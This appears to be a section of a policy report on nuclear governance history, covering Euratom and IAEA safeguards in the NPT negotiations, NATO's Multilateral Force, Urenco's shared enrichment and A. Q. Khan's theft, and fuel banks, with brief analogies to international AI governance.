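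Under a 1958 agreement, the United States became Euratom's supplier of enriched uranium for Western European reactors, with no role for the IAEA. Euratom promised only to consult the IAEA about making the two inspection systems reasonably compatible. The American Atomic Energy Commission and the congressional committee on atomic energy disliked this because they thought it would undermine an agency in which the United States had the most influence. Britain and Canada would also have preferred IAEA inspection. But the Commission and the committee gave way to the State Department, which cared more about European unity, and the one opportunity for a supplier to make outside inspection a condition of providing fuel passed.

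Euratom's members, for their part, wanted to keep the IAEA out because they worried about industrial espionage by its inspectors, who might be Soviet citizens. Francis Perrin, the head of French atomic energy, told his American counterpart Glenn Seaborg in 1964 that inspectors could come from "any country, like Russia".

Moscow saw Euratom as a group of states that checked one another's reactors and reported that all was well. Most of them were in NATO's military structure, and one was the state Moscow feared most. Soviet diplomats called this self-inspection. The Soviet Union did little beyond protesting, but its restraint does not show that it accepted the arrangement, because attacking a member would have meant war with NATO.

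### Three years over one article

The dispute became urgent when the superpowers began talks on the NPT. A ban on making nuclear weapons needed some means of verification, and Article III, on safeguards, took longer to negotiate than any other article.

| Date and source | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 1965, United States | States cooperate in applying IAEA "or equivalent" safeguards | Moscow would not treat Euratom as equivalent |
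| November 1966, Soviet Union | Non-nuclear states accept IAEA safeguards on all peaceful activities | West Germany and other Euratom members resisted |
| November 1966, United States | Non-nuclear states accept "international" safeguards, with no agency named | Moscow objected that Euratom could still inspect itself |
| March 1967, United States | Euratom goes on inspecting and the IAEA verifies its work; if they cannot agree on how within three years, IAEA safeguards apply | West Germany rejected the deadline version |
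| Mid-1967, Soviet and American diplomats in Geneva | Non-nuclear states conclude agreements with the IAEA, alone or together | Adopted, with changes, in January 1968 |

Moscow did not insist on inspection at first. Its first draft of the treaty, in September 1965, had no safeguards article, and in talks that autumn a Soviet diplomat suggested that American and Soviet intelligence agencies could do the checking. By March 1966 the Soviet delegation was willing to consider IAEA safeguards for non-nuclear states. That September a senior Soviet atomic official told Seaborg that the position had changed mainly because of concern about West Germany, and that if the Americans could get West German reactors under IAEA inspection, the Soviet Union would make sure Eastern Europe followed. Seaborg concluded that Moscow would accept compulsory inspection provided that none of it took place in the Soviet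 Union and that Euratom lost its standing as the IAEA's equal.

Euratom's members disagreed about the treaty. Bunn recalls that Belgium and the Netherlands wanted it even if it brought some outside inspection, while West Germany and Italy were doubtful, partly because they were unsure about permanently giving up the option of nuclear weapons. France would not take part in the talks. In February 1967, a West German official said his government wanted to avoid a safeguards article altogether. Failing that, it wanted to have the same rules for the nuclear powers, protect Euratom, and replace inspectors where possible with automatic instruments at key points in the fuel cycle. Some of this was obstruction, as Soviet diplomats suspected, but the complaint about unequal treatment was fair because the two governments drafting the article did not plan to accept compulsory inspection themselves.

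American officials had to weigh an ally's wishes against a treaty they wanted, and many had come to share the Soviet objection to self-inspection. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said in a television interview that he did not doubt Euratom's inspectors, but he worried that other groups of states might form "families" and claim the same right to inspect themselves. Spurgeon Keeny, a White House adviser, imagined a Sovatom and an Arabatom. Japan, which had no regional group of its own, also objected.

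The deputy director of the American arms control agency proposed the idea that eventually worked, comparing Euratom to a company's bookkeepers and the IAEA to an outside accountant. Euratom would go on keeping the books, and the IAEA would check them periodically. West Germany and Italy did not like this any better at first. The March 1967 version added a three-year deadline, after which the dispute would be settled against Euratom by default. West Germany rejected that version even though its new foreign minister, Willy Brandt, thought it acceptable.

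While the official positions were stuck, Bunn and Timerbaev kept talking informally. A member of the Soviet delegation had noticed that the new treaty for a nuclear-free zone in Latin America let states accept IAEA safeguards through bilateral or multilateral agreements. Timerbaev suggested borrowing the idea. Non-nuclear states would have to conclude agreements with the IAEA, but could do so "either individually or together with other States". Everyone would understand that this wording referred to Euratom, though the text would not name it.

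Neither delegation had authority to agree to this, so the Americans reported it to Washington as a Soviet draft and the Soviets reported it to Moscow as an American one. This nearly failed when the American ambassador in Moscow raised the "Roshchin plan", named after the Soviet delegate. Andrei Gromyko, now foreign minister, replied about the "Foster plan", named after the American delegate.

In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the treaty with Article III, on safeguards, left blank. That autumn the allies won some changes, including that safeguards would follow nuclear material and not installations. Moscow accepted this, reasoning that inspectors who track the fuel must look inside the reactor anyway. In December President Lyndon Johnson wrote to the West German chancellor, pressing him to accept, and on January 18, 1968, the United States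 and the Soviet Union presented a complete text.

Despite Moscow's public complaint about "self-inspection," Timerbaev also records that Soviet officials reckoned France, Belgium and the Netherlands did not want a German bomb either, and so had their own reason to watch West German plants closely. If they were right, Euratom's inspections had never been as worthless as the complaint implied. Moscow still wanted someone outside the alliance to confirm them.

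### The auditor's terms

The phrase "together with other States" left for later the hard question of how much auditing the IAEA would do. Euratom's non-nuclear members withheld ratification of the NPT until the IAEA had worked out standards they could accept, and Bunn thinks this gave them enough leverage to protect Euratom's place in the system.

The outcome was the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark...* (1973), usually called INFCIRC/193 after its document number. Its parties are the IAEA, Euratom and seven non-nuclear states. France, a nuclear-weapon state outside the NPT, is not a party. Under Article 3, Euratom applies its own safeguards and the IAEA verifies Euratom's findings. The IAEA's verification must include independent measurements and observations, but it must also take account of how effective Euratom's system is, and both organizations must avoid duplicating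 work.

Other articles address the earlier fear that inspectors would spy. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs. Article 7 favors the use of instruments at "certain strategic points", much as the West German government had asked in 1967. If Euratom considers a plant's design especially sensitive, the IAEA's staff can study the documents on Euratom's premises without taking them away. Euratom and the states must consent to each inspector, so they could turn down a Soviet citizen. If repeated refusals impeded inspections, the matter would go to the IAEA's board, which could also act if inspectors could not verify that material had stayed in peaceful use.

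This gave the Soviet Union only indirect visibility into German plants. Soviet nationals might never enter one, and the IAEA could not share its inspectors' findings with any single government. Moscow had to trust an agency that it had helped set up and whose inspection rules it had supported. The Soviet Union had called Euratom a cover for German rearmament, but it gave up its demand that the IAEA alone do the inspecting and accepted a fairly modest audit of Euratom.

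It is hard to tell whether the audit changed Moscow's mind. Euratom offers something close to a before-and-after comparison, since its members, plants and legal powers stayed much the same while outside verification was added. But Bonn had a new government by then, with a foreign minister who told the Americans that Germany did not want nuclear weapons, and Moscow badly wanted the treaty. The MLF had also gone, which removed the more direct possible route to a German bomb.

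### A fleet with mixed crews

By 1960 the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017), by an American who was then a NATO official, describes the custody rules. American personnel kept the warheads. Allied forces could own the aircraft and missiles that would carry them, but could arm these only after the American president released the warheads in wartime. Arrangements that also required the host government's agreement were called "two-key" systems.

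West Germany wanted more of a say than this gave it. American officials worried that it might otherwise seek a bomb of its own or join a European nuclear bloc outside NATO. In February 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told President John F. Kennedy that eight more countries could have nuclear weapons within ten years. The MLF was meant to remove the motive for national nuclear forces by giving allies a part in a common one.

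The United States announced the idea of the Multilateral Force to its allies in December 1960 and to the public two years later. At first the force might have included bombers and submarines, but Kennedy settled on surface ships in February 1963. Crews of mixed nationality would have manned them under NATO's supreme commander, who is always an American, and any member of the alliance could have joined. Firing would have required unanimous agreement, which would have given the United States a veto. American law also left the release of warheads to the president.

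By the American definition, the MLF was not proliferation. Johnson wrote to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in January 1966 that a state had acquired nuclear weapons if it had its own national capability or could fire them without the agreement of an existing nuclear power. Having sailors on MLF ships would have given West Germany neither.

### Why the American veto did not reassure Moscow

Soviet officials considered how the arrangement might change. In April 1963, Rusk showed Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin a draft treaty that would have permitted a multilateral force. Dobrynin predicted that West Germany would first try to replace unanimity with majority voting, "and thus eliminate the US veto". The unanimity rule would last only as long as the members were willing to keep it, and by the time they voted to change it, German officers would have spent years serving with the missiles.

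German politicians supplied evidence for this reading. In 1964 Chancellor Ludwig Erhard said, first privately and then publicly, that Bonn and Washington could share nuclear weapons between themselves if the MLF failed. Johnson warned him against the idea. That December, Gromyko told Rusk that Moscow would regard an MLF "in whatever form" as a hostile act.

Some of Kennedy's advisers had thought the Soviets would not mind the Multilateral Force, since they could build a similar force in the Warsaw Pact. But the Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, saw no advantage in one, and Moscow was unlikely to give its allies a say in its nuclear decisions.

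American officials could not always tell whether the protests were sincere or just a way to divide NATO. They surely served that purpose, but the private record suggests that the fear was also real, though limited. In October 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his Warsaw Pact allies that he would not oppose NATO's nuclear sharing so long as a non-proliferation agreement bound West Germany. Gomułka was furious and wanted an explicit ban on multilateral forces. Khrushchev had no Western audience to impress when he told his own side that he could accept American bombs in Germany under American custody.

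Moscow tolerated the existing two-key arrangements but refused the MLF, although both relied on an American veto. The most likely explanation is physical and political rather than legal. Under the two-key system, a German government that wanted the warheads would have had to take them from American guards. In the MLF, it would have been a part-owner of the force, with crews aboard and a claim to a larger say over time.

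Soviet opposition was only one reason the MLF failed. France opposed it as a tool of American leadership. Britain backed it at first but grew uneasy about German access, and in January 1965 offered a rival scheme, an Atlantic Nuclear Force that would have absorbed British bombers and submarines. Johnson concluded that no plan would satisfy both the Germans and the British. He had already stopped pressing the allies to agree and had leaked his own instructions to make the change known. The *New York Times* ran a mock obituary of the fleet in December 1965.

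### From the fleet to Articles I and II

An abandoned project can still block a treaty if nobody will admit that it has been abandoned. The American draft NPT of August 1965 would have forbidden the transfer of nuclear weapons into the *national* control of a non-nuclear state, which left room for a jointly owned force. The Soviet draft a month later would have forbidden non-nuclear states to take part in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons. Read strictly, the Soviet wording could have outlawed NATO's existing arrangements as well as a joint force. Keeny thought the Soviets might drop the language that threatened NATO if the Americans dropped the MLF.

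The United States needed something else to offer the Germans. McNamara had proposed a committee in which allied defense ministers would discuss nuclear strategy and planning. Officials called this the "software" solution, as opposed to the "hardware" of ships and missiles. The Soviets protested against it too, since it would give West Germany a role in working out strategy. But by June 1966 Dobrynin was telling the Americans that consultation did not concern Moscow. His government wanted to know whether a German could ever fire an American weapon over American objections.

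A compromise took shape in September 1966. Rusk assured Gromyko in New York that the United States had never meant to give up control of its weapons to a mixed force. In Washington, Erhard told Johnson that nobody expected a "hardware solution" (a jointly owned nuclear force) any longer, as long as Germans knew what voice they would have in strategy. Gromyko agreed that the treaty should state only what it prohibited, and that it would cover warheads but not the aircraft or missiles that carried them. Soviet negotiators dropped wording that would have banned training, "access" to nuclear weapons, and the placement of those weapons on allied soil.

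Johnson still refused the first joint draft because it explicitly mentioned transfers through military alliances and groups of states, which made it look like a deal at Germany's expense. After two more months, the negotiators found wording that banned a multilateral force without mentioning one. Article I bars the transfer of nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", which includes an alliance with a jointly owned fleet. Article II bars non-nuclear states from receiving either. The two sides agreed on both articles in December 1966, and the text went into the treaty unchanged.

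The Soviet Union thus got its ban in exchange for tolerating a kind of sharing it had recently denounced, which makes it harder to argue that it objected to sharing as such. It accepted an arrangement in which West Germans helped to plan nuclear war, but refused one in which they would have co-owned the weapons. With Euratom, too, it let Germans keep their reactors and even a right to enrich uranium, once someone outside the alliance could check where the material went. The MLF offered no equivalent check, because inspectors can confirm that no uranium is missing from a fuel plant but not that a future German government will respect a voting rule.

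### What survived, and what Russia now disputes

NATO set up its Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966, with a permanent seat for West Germany. American warheads stayed in Europe under American custody, and allied crews continued to train with the aircraft and missiles that would deliver them.

Washington wanted to be sure that Moscow understood this. In April 1967 the head of the American delegation gave his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, a written list of answers to the allies' questions. According to the list, the NPT would not restrict delivery vehicles, consultation and planning, or the placement of American weapons on allied territory, so long as control did not pass to the allies. The treaty would no longer apply once there was a decision to go to war, and a future federal Europe could inherit British or French weapons. Roshchin replied a month later that the Soviet Union would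 not be bound by a unilateral interpretation. He objected to the answer about a federal Europe, which Soviet officials considered unrealistic anyway, but did not contest the others. Moscow stayed silent when Rusk repeated the answers to the Senate in 1968.

Russia broke with this position in 2014. At the NPT review conference the following year, its delegate accused the United States and its allies of violating Articles I and II by training soldiers from non-nuclear states to use nuclear weapons and including those states in nuclear planning. Alberque replies that American and Soviet negotiators wrote the articles so that such arrangements could continue. He is hardly neutral, but Timerbaev, who negotiated for the Soviet side, gives much the same account. Timerbaev considered the American weapons in Europe legal, although by the 1990s he thought they were a relic of the Cold War, especially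 since Russia had withdrawn its own weapons to its territory.

Russia's complaint is weak as history, because Moscow had known about the arrangements it called illegal, and negotiated around them, for half a century. The bargain did leave Russia some room, though. Gromyko had agreed to keep consultation out of the treaty's text but reserved the right to return to the subject, so the Soviet Union never signed a statement that NATO's arrangements were lawful. NATO also has to argue that the treaty stops applying in a general war, because that is when an allied pilot would take off with an American bomb. Alberque notes that Russia made the accusation while the United States was charging it with breaking two other agreements, the 1994 Budapest Memorandum on Ukraine's security and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

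## URENCO: enrichment shared by three states

On March 4, 1970, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo to develop the gas centrifuge together. Their company, Urenco, has enriched uranium for power reactors ever since. The Soviet Union had spent years resisting anything that might lead to a West German bomb, yet it tolerated a venture that gave West Germany a one-third share in an enrichment business. Pakistan made material for its bombs using centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan got from Urenco.

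### Why three programs became one

The United States had been trying to keep the centrifuge from spreading since 1954, when it stopped a company in occupied Germany from selling centrifuges to Brazil (National Security Archive, 2015). *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes US specialists' conclusion that classification could hold back only the latest advances, so governments would also have to control centrifuge exports and the uranium trade.

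By the late 1960s the British, Dutch and West Germans had each made progress with centrifuges, but Western Europe still depended on American plants for most of its enriched uranium. The UK government's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971), the English text of the Treaty of Almelo, opens with commercial reasons for working together. The three governments expected nuclear power to grow rapidly and wanted Europe to have substantial enrichment capacity of its own. Pooling their work would let them share development costs and avoid competing for the same customers.

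Britain also had a political motive. Schrafstetter and Twigge (2002), in *Spinning into Europe*, use declassified records to treat the project as part of Harold Wilson's campaign to take Britain into the Common Market, the forerunner of the European Union. They argue that his government limited the partnership to the Dutch and the West Germans to weaken France's leading role in Europe and its ties with West Germany.

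West Germany was able to enter the enrichment industry, which would have alarmed its neighbors if it had done so alone. The Netherlands gained two larger partners and access to their markets. The Dutch and the British could also observe the German work more closely than any inspection agreement of the time could have allowed.

### The company and the Joint Committee

The treaty gives each government, or the companies it nominates, the right to an equal share. The British and Dutch states each hold a third of Urenco, and the German utilities RWE and E.ON own the remaining third. Urenco's managers run the plants and sign the contracts. In a December 2019 letter, the Dutch government told parliament that the state, as a shareholder, could not see those contracts.

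The three governments exercise their control mainly through the Joint Committee, on which each has one representative and one vote. Its decisions must be unanimous. The committee decides questions about safeguards and secrecy, and approves the sites of major plants. It must agree before anyone sends centrifuges, enriched uranium or technical information outside the three countries, or licenses the technology there. It can also issue directives that the company must carry out.

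This gives every partner a veto. If the partners deadlock over an export, the centrifuges stay where they are and the cautious partner gets its way, whereas the veto that Baruch wanted to remove could shield a violator.

Other articles bar the partners from exploiting the centrifuge commercially outside the venture. A partner with a new research program for commercial use must first offer it to the joint companies, which have four months to accept. The companies must try to fill every order from customers in the three countries. If they lack the money to expand, they must still supply a country that provides the missing money.

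After the first ten years, any partner could leave on a year's notice, but its duties on secrecy, weapons and safeguards would remain in force until the governments agreed on a replacement. The treaty offers less protection against a host state that seizes the plant on its territory, because disputes go to arbitration and a partner can block even that on security grounds. Ordinary changes of ownership have been orderly. Reuters' *UK says to proceed with plans to sell Urenco stake* reported that Britain first obtained Dutch and German agreement when it decided in 2013 to offer its shares for sale. Britain still holds those shares.

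### How the partners answered fears about West Germany

Dutch communists objected to West Germany's role in URENCO, according to WISE, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. In Britain, a member of parliament asked the government to ensure that the pooling of knowledge would not help non-nuclear states make weapons (Hansard, *HC Deb 24 February 1972 vol 831 c368W*, 1972).

Article VI of the Treaty of Almelo prohibits the partners from letting anything from the collaboration help non-nuclear-weapon states, including those among the partners, acquire nuclear weapons. They must also ensure that the joint companies never produce weapons-grade uranium for weapons. The treaty took effect in July 1971. West Germany had signed the NPT in 1969 but did not ratify it until 1975, so its commitments to its two partners became binding before its NPT commitments to other countries.

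Inspection also had several layers. Article VII relied on Euratom's inspectors in the Netherlands and West Germany and on Britain's own accounting, and the partners visited one another to check that these measures were adequate. It also allowed for inspection by the IAEA, which began to verify Euratom's work in these countries in 1977.

The location of the centrifuges provided a more physical safeguard. Urenco's first plants were at Almelo in the Netherlands and Capenhurst in England, and even the West German pilot plant was at Almelo. West Germany had no commercial centrifuge plant on its own soil until Gronau opened in 1985. Until then, a West German government that wanted the centrifuges would have had to take them from the Dutch, much as it would have had to take NATO's warheads from American guards.

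Moscow's conduct suggests that this was enough. On March 5, 1970, the day after the signing in Almelo, the Soviet Union and the United States deposited their ratifications of the NPT and brought it into force. Soviet negotiators had already accepted that the NPT would let West Germany enrich uranium under inspection. If Moscow had believed that the new venture wrecked that bargain, it could have withheld its ratification. In the 1970s the Soviet Union also sold enrichment services to West German utilities. Moscow tolerated the venture rather than approving it, and its choices were limited in the same ways as with Euratom.

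### What A. Q. Khan took

In 1972, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering laboratory that was a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. In late 1974, a few months after India's first nuclear test, Khan spent time at Almelo helping to translate German documents about an advanced centrifuge. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with design information and knowledge of the firms that made the parts, and soon took charge of an enrichment program there. In 1983, a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of attempted espionage, but an appeal court overturned the verdict on procedural grounds.

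The Joint Committee's veto over technology transfer was in force throughout, and the partners would surely have refused if Pakistan had applied for the designs. Khan instead copied them without seeking approval. A veto can restrain governments and companies, but it does little to stop a contractor's employee from copying documents he handles at work.

A purely Dutch program could have lost its designs in the same way, but sharing made the loss larger. Khan saw German work in the Netherlands only because the partners were exchanging documents and needed them in Dutch.

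To turn the designs into a working plant, Pakistan still had to buy parts abroad and learn to connect large numbers of centrifuges and run them together. A 1960 study by the American company Union Carbide, which the National Security Archive summarizes, had singled out that difficulty. But Khan had saved Pakistan years of development, and he later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Urenco's owners could not recall a design or stop Khan from passing it on, whereas a supplier that regrets selling reactor fuel can refuse the next delivery.

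The affair became public in 1979. That October, eight years after the treaty took effect, the partners were still arguing about who should check how they kept their technology secret. The Joint Committee's working group on security, meeting to revise its rules, complained that the committee had asked Urenco to report on how the partner countries handled classified information, a job the working group thought was its own. The complaint is recorded in a British Foreign Office file, *Pages 165-171 from FCO 96/1077* (2023).

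### Inspecting the hall without learning the design

Khan's theft gave Urenco's owners more reason to keep outsiders away from their centrifuges, but the IAEA could not rule out weapons work without sending inspectors into the centrifuge halls. Inspectors could measure the uranium going in and out, but an operator might still have reconnected some of the machines to make highly enriched uranium from undeclared material.

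From 1980 to 1983, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia worked on this problem with the IAEA and Euratom in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. They agreed that inspectors would do most of their measuring outside the halls, at the points where uranium enters and leaves. Inspectors could also demand entry to the halls without warning a limited number of times a year, and the operator would have to admit them within two hours.

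An operator could not undo a large change to the piping in two hours. Inside, inspectors follow an agreed route and look for altered connections or unexpected equipment that could feed in or draw off uranium. The rotor, the part worth stealing, spins inside a sealed casing, so inspectors can do this without seeing it. In the 1990s the IAEA added swipe samples. A cloth wiped over a surface can pick up particles of HEU long after an operator has removed the rest.

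This partly meets Barnett and Scher's requirement that AI projects be secure but still visible to rival governments. It works because detecting misuse doesn't require access to the secret technology; an inspector can tell that a plant has made HEU without knowing how to build a centrifuge. However, the method covers only declared plants, and a government that had decided to break its promises could refuse to admit inspectors.

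### Black-box plants in the United States and France

Urenco's owners later adopted a black-box arrangement that let them expand abroad without repeating the exchange of designs that had helped Khan. Under this arrangement, the host or co-owners of a plant receive its output but have no access to its key technology.

The Treaty of Washington (1992) set the terms for the United States. Its preamble, reproduced in umweltFAIRaendern's *URENCO Vertrag von Washington* (2012), describes a framework for a joint venture in the United States that would use the process developed by the three European countries. The United States promised to use the technology only for peaceful purposes. Urenco owns the resulting plant, which opened in Eunice, New Mexico, in 2010.

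That promise appears to constrain even the United States. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) notes that the United States has had no plant able to make HEU since it dismantled its diffusion plants. The country has hired BWXT to build a pilot plant for military enrichment, although Urenco already runs a much larger plant in New Mexico.

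France joined through the Treaty of Cardiff, which the four governments signed in July 2005. The treaty took effect on July 1, 2006, according to Laka, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy. Areva, the French nuclear company, wanted to replace an aging plant with one that used Urenco's centrifuges, so it bought half of the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which develops and makes them. The treaty text published by the UK government records Areva's intention to use the process for purposes other than making weapons-grade uranium for weapons. Orano, Areva's successor, now holds the French half of ETC and runs the new plant, Georges Besse II, but ETC does not share the centrifuge designs.

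Black-box terms protect against the spread of technology better than they protect against breakout. A host that seized the plant could keep running the centrifuges, which would provide the same enrichment capacity, measured in SWU, as if the host had built them. It would struggle to replace centrifuges that failed or to build a second, secret plant. It could cut one open, but working out how to manufacture a centrifuge from the pieces would take time.

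### Eurodif and Iran's missing uranium

Georges Besse II replaced a plant owned by Eurodif, a company that France founded in 1973 with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden. The older plant, at Tricastin in southern France, enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion. France supplied and controlled the technology, and its partners paid for shares in the output. Sweden soon withdrew. In 1975 Iran, under the Shah, took over Sweden's share through a Franco-Iranian holding company, which entitled it to about a tenth of the output. Iran also lent $1 billion toward the plant's construction but gained no knowledge of how to build one.

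The plant started up in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. Iran's new leaders cancelled most of the Shah's nuclear program, stopped paying and demanded the loan back. They later changed their minds about nuclear power and asked for the uranium as well. France refused, arguing that the supply contract had lapsed. The two governments settled the financial dispute in 1991, when France agreed to repay the rest of the loan with interest. Iran remained an indirect shareholder in Eurodif but had no right to its enriched uranium and never received any.

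Iranian officials cite the episode as proof that a share in a foreign plant does not guarantee fuel. It is weaker evidence of French bad faith than they suggest, because Iran abandoned the contract first and had no working power reactor that needed the fuel. Their argument about dependence is stronger, because when relations collapsed, France had the plant, the technology and the uranium, while Iran had a shareholding and a claim for its money. Iran had no equivalent of the Joint Committee votes and treaty duty of supply that Urenco's founders could count on.

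| Partner and venture | What it owns or owned | What it receives | Access to the key technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco's three founders | A third each | Profits and a right to enrichment services | Yes, through pooled research |
| United States, Eunice | Nothing (Urenco owns the plant) | Enriched uranium made on its territory | No |
| France, Georges Besse II | The plant and half of ETC, through Orano | Enriched uranium | No |
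| Iran, Eurodif | An indirect share of about a tenth | A right to uranium that never arrived | No |

The arrangement least likely to spread technology thus also leaves a junior partner most exposed. France could accept black-box centrifuges because it already had nuclear weapons, hosted its own plant and co-owned the supplier. Iran, by contrast, could conclude from Eurodif that it needed centrifuges at home.

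### Urenco's plants now

Urenco's *Annual report and accounts 2025* puts its capacity at 17.2 million SWU a year. If the owners used all of it for weapons, it could produce about 3,200 significant quantities of HEU a year.

The company is growing as Western utilities try to stop buying from Russia. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026), Almelo should grow from 5.1 million SWU a year to about 6.6 million when its second new stage comes online in 2030. Eunice, which had 4.9 million in 2023, is adding 0.7 million by 2027, and Gronau will probably add about 0.3 million. In June 2026 Urenco announced another plant at Eunice that will raise output there by nearly half. Urenco plans to add a total of 4.6 million SWU worldwide by 2036, according to its *Half Year 2026 Unaudited Financial Results* (2026).

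Urenco is also raising its enrichment levels. At the end of 2025, its Eunice plant began making uranium enriched to as much as 10%, about twice the usual maximum for reactor fuel. World Nuclear News' *Urenco’s Capenhurst site produces LEU+ in first trial run* describes a five-day trial in England, ending on May 1, 2026, that reached 7%. From 2031, Urenco plans to offer uranium enriched up to 19.75% from Capenhurst for new types of reactor. That level still just counts as LEU, but reaching it takes more than nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90%. The Treaty of Almelo restricts the purpose of enrichment but sets no ceiling on its level, so higher levels for civilian fuel need no amendment. They do, however, leave inspectors less time to catch a diversion.

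### Britain's request for submarine fuel

On June 29, 2026, Urenco announced that the British government had asked it to help rebuild a national supply of reactor fuel for defense. Britain's submarine reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. Britain made its own highly enriched uranium until 1962 and has relied on the United States since. The International Panel on Fissile Materials links the request to doubts about future American supplies.

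The treaty gives Britain considerable freedom to enrich uranium for submarine fuel. Its ban on weapons-grade uranium from the joint companies applies only to material for weapons, so it does not cover submarine fuel. The panel thinks the partners would probably object to using the commercial plant at Capenhurst. Britain could instead build a separate military plant, because the treaty forbids only commercial use of the centrifuge outside the partnership. The treaty's safeguards would not apply to such a plant.

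The Joint Committee also has no explicit power to deny centrifuges to one of its own members. The partners could still block the supply through ETC, a private company in which Urenco and Orano have equal shares and their governments can instruct the directors how to vote. ETC therefore gives a worried partner a better way to stop the supply than the treaty does.

The Dutch have shown no wish to use it. In *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, Foreign Minister Berendsen (2026) told parliament that when Urenco was founded, Britain had reserved the right to use the company's technology for national defense, and that Urenco was obliged to cooperate. He added that the British plan would contribute to the security of the Netherlands and its allies. The panel could not establish whether anyone had documented the reservation at the time.

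Germany seems to be moving closer as well. In November 2026, Reuters' *L'Allemagne envisagerait de racheter les participations de RWE et d'E.ON* cited three unnamed sources who said that the government planned to buy RWE and E.ON's third of Urenco to gain influence over European nuclear deterrence. The deal might cost up to €4 billion and would not close before mid-2027. Sources in the German parliament confirmed the plan to dpa-AFX (*ROUNDUP/Berichte*, 2026), but the ministries would not comment. *Medien* (Käckenhoff and Hansen, 2026) relays a newspaper report that Urenco no longer has strategic value for the two utilities since Germany gave up nuclear power, and that they dislike its growing military role.

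taz's *Atomare Rüstung* adds that the possibility of an American purchase had put pressure on Berlin, and that Britain had asked the Germans to step in. It also quotes Mona Neubaur, whose ministry oversees nuclear safety in the state where Gronau stands. She said that supporting a turn toward military work would contradict Germany's energy and security interests.

None of this would give Germany a bomb, which the NPT and the 1990 reunification treaty both forbid. But it shows how much the partners' vetoes depend on their politics. In 1970 the Dutch and the British had reason to watch the Germans. The three are now allies worried about Russia, which has no vote in the Joint Committee or at ETC. The panel argues that if Britain builds the plant, it will need a way to prove that the uranium goes into submarines, or its pledge to make no more material for weapons will lose credibility.

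## Nuclear fuel banks and guaranteed supply

Most countries with nuclear power buy enriched uranium abroad, and a foreign supplier may stop selling for political reasons. A government that fears this can build its own enrichment plant, as Iran did after its experience with Eurodif, but its neighbors may then fear that it will build a bomb. Governments created nuclear fuel banks, reserves of low-enriched uranium (LEU), to give countries less reason to build such plants. If a political dispute cuts off a country's usual supply, its government can buy from the reserve instead.

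Urenco's partners eased suspicion by sharing an enrichment plant, whereas fuel banks offer countries enriched uranium in the hope that they will not want a plant. Some proposals to share the benefits of AI rest on the same hope. Early supporters of fuel banks wanted recipients to renounce enrichment in return, but countries can use the Russian and IAEA reserves without promising to do so. It is therefore unclear how much these reserves discourage countries from enriching uranium.

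### Eisenhower's pool and the studies that followed

On December 8, 1953, President Dwight D. Eisenhower proposed a much smaller scheme than Baruch's to the UN General Assembly. Under the plan in *Atoms for Peace Speech* (Eisenhower, 1953), the United States, the Soviet Union and other governments would give part of their uranium and fissile material to a new international agency. The agency would store it in a "bank of fissionable material", safe from surprise seizure, and distribute it for use in medicine and farming and to generate electricity in countries short of power. Eisenhower thought the plan could start with small contributions and without a worldwide system of inspection, the issue that had divided the Baruch negotiators.

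The pool of nuclear material that Eisenhower proposed would have reduced the material available for American and Soviet bombs, whereas later fuel banks aim to keep other countries from building enrichment plants. The agency he proposed became the IAEA, but it never acted as the bank he described. Congress preferred to supply foreign partners directly, under American safeguards.

Interest revived after India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. The oil crisis had also led governments to expect many more reactors, and with them more reprocessing plants. The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), an expert report often called INFCIRC/640 after its document number, recounts the studies that followed:

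- An IAEA study of regional fuel cycle centers (1975–77) found them technically sound, but warned about technology transfer, physical security and the risk that a host state would obstruct its partners.
- The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (1977–80), with more than 500 experts from 46 countries, concluded that no fuel cycle was inherently safer than the others and that technical measures could not make up for weak international rules.
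- A group on plutonium storage (1978–82) looked at how the IAEA might use a power in its statute to hold countries' plutonium, but reached no consensus.
- The Committee on Assurances of Supply (1980–87) also ended without agreement, as did a UN conference in 1987 that had taken seven years to prepare.

Most of this work judged joint arrangements feasible and economically attractive. It came to nothing mainly because governments could not agree on what a country should promise in return for taking part. Then reactor building slowed in much of the industrialized world, and the fear of a large plutonium trade faded.

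### The options of 2005

Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, reopened the question in 2003 and appointed an independent expert group in June 2004. The group reported in February 2005, not long after Khan's supply network was exposed. Its options ranged from supply guarantees to joint ownership of plants.

| Option | How it would work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' guarantee | Enrichment companies promise to serve a country whose usual supplier refuses | Idle capacity costs money, and a buyer may see the suppliers as one bloc |
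| Guarantee by several governments | Governments promise access, and companies carry out the work | Much the same |
| IAEA guarantee | The IAEA owns a stock or arranges backup supply with governments | The IAEA's Board, made up of member states, must approve |
| Conversion of a national plant | Several states take over a plant that one state built | More states may learn the technology |
| New joint plant | Several states build and own it together | The host could expel foreign staff and break out |

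The group thought the market already met most countries' needs. Over two years, one Finnish power plant had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies. A guarantee would matter more to a country that feared losing all its suppliers at once. In 2011 nine EU countries, Russia and the United States returned to the idea of guaranteed enrichment services in a proposal that the IAEA circulated.

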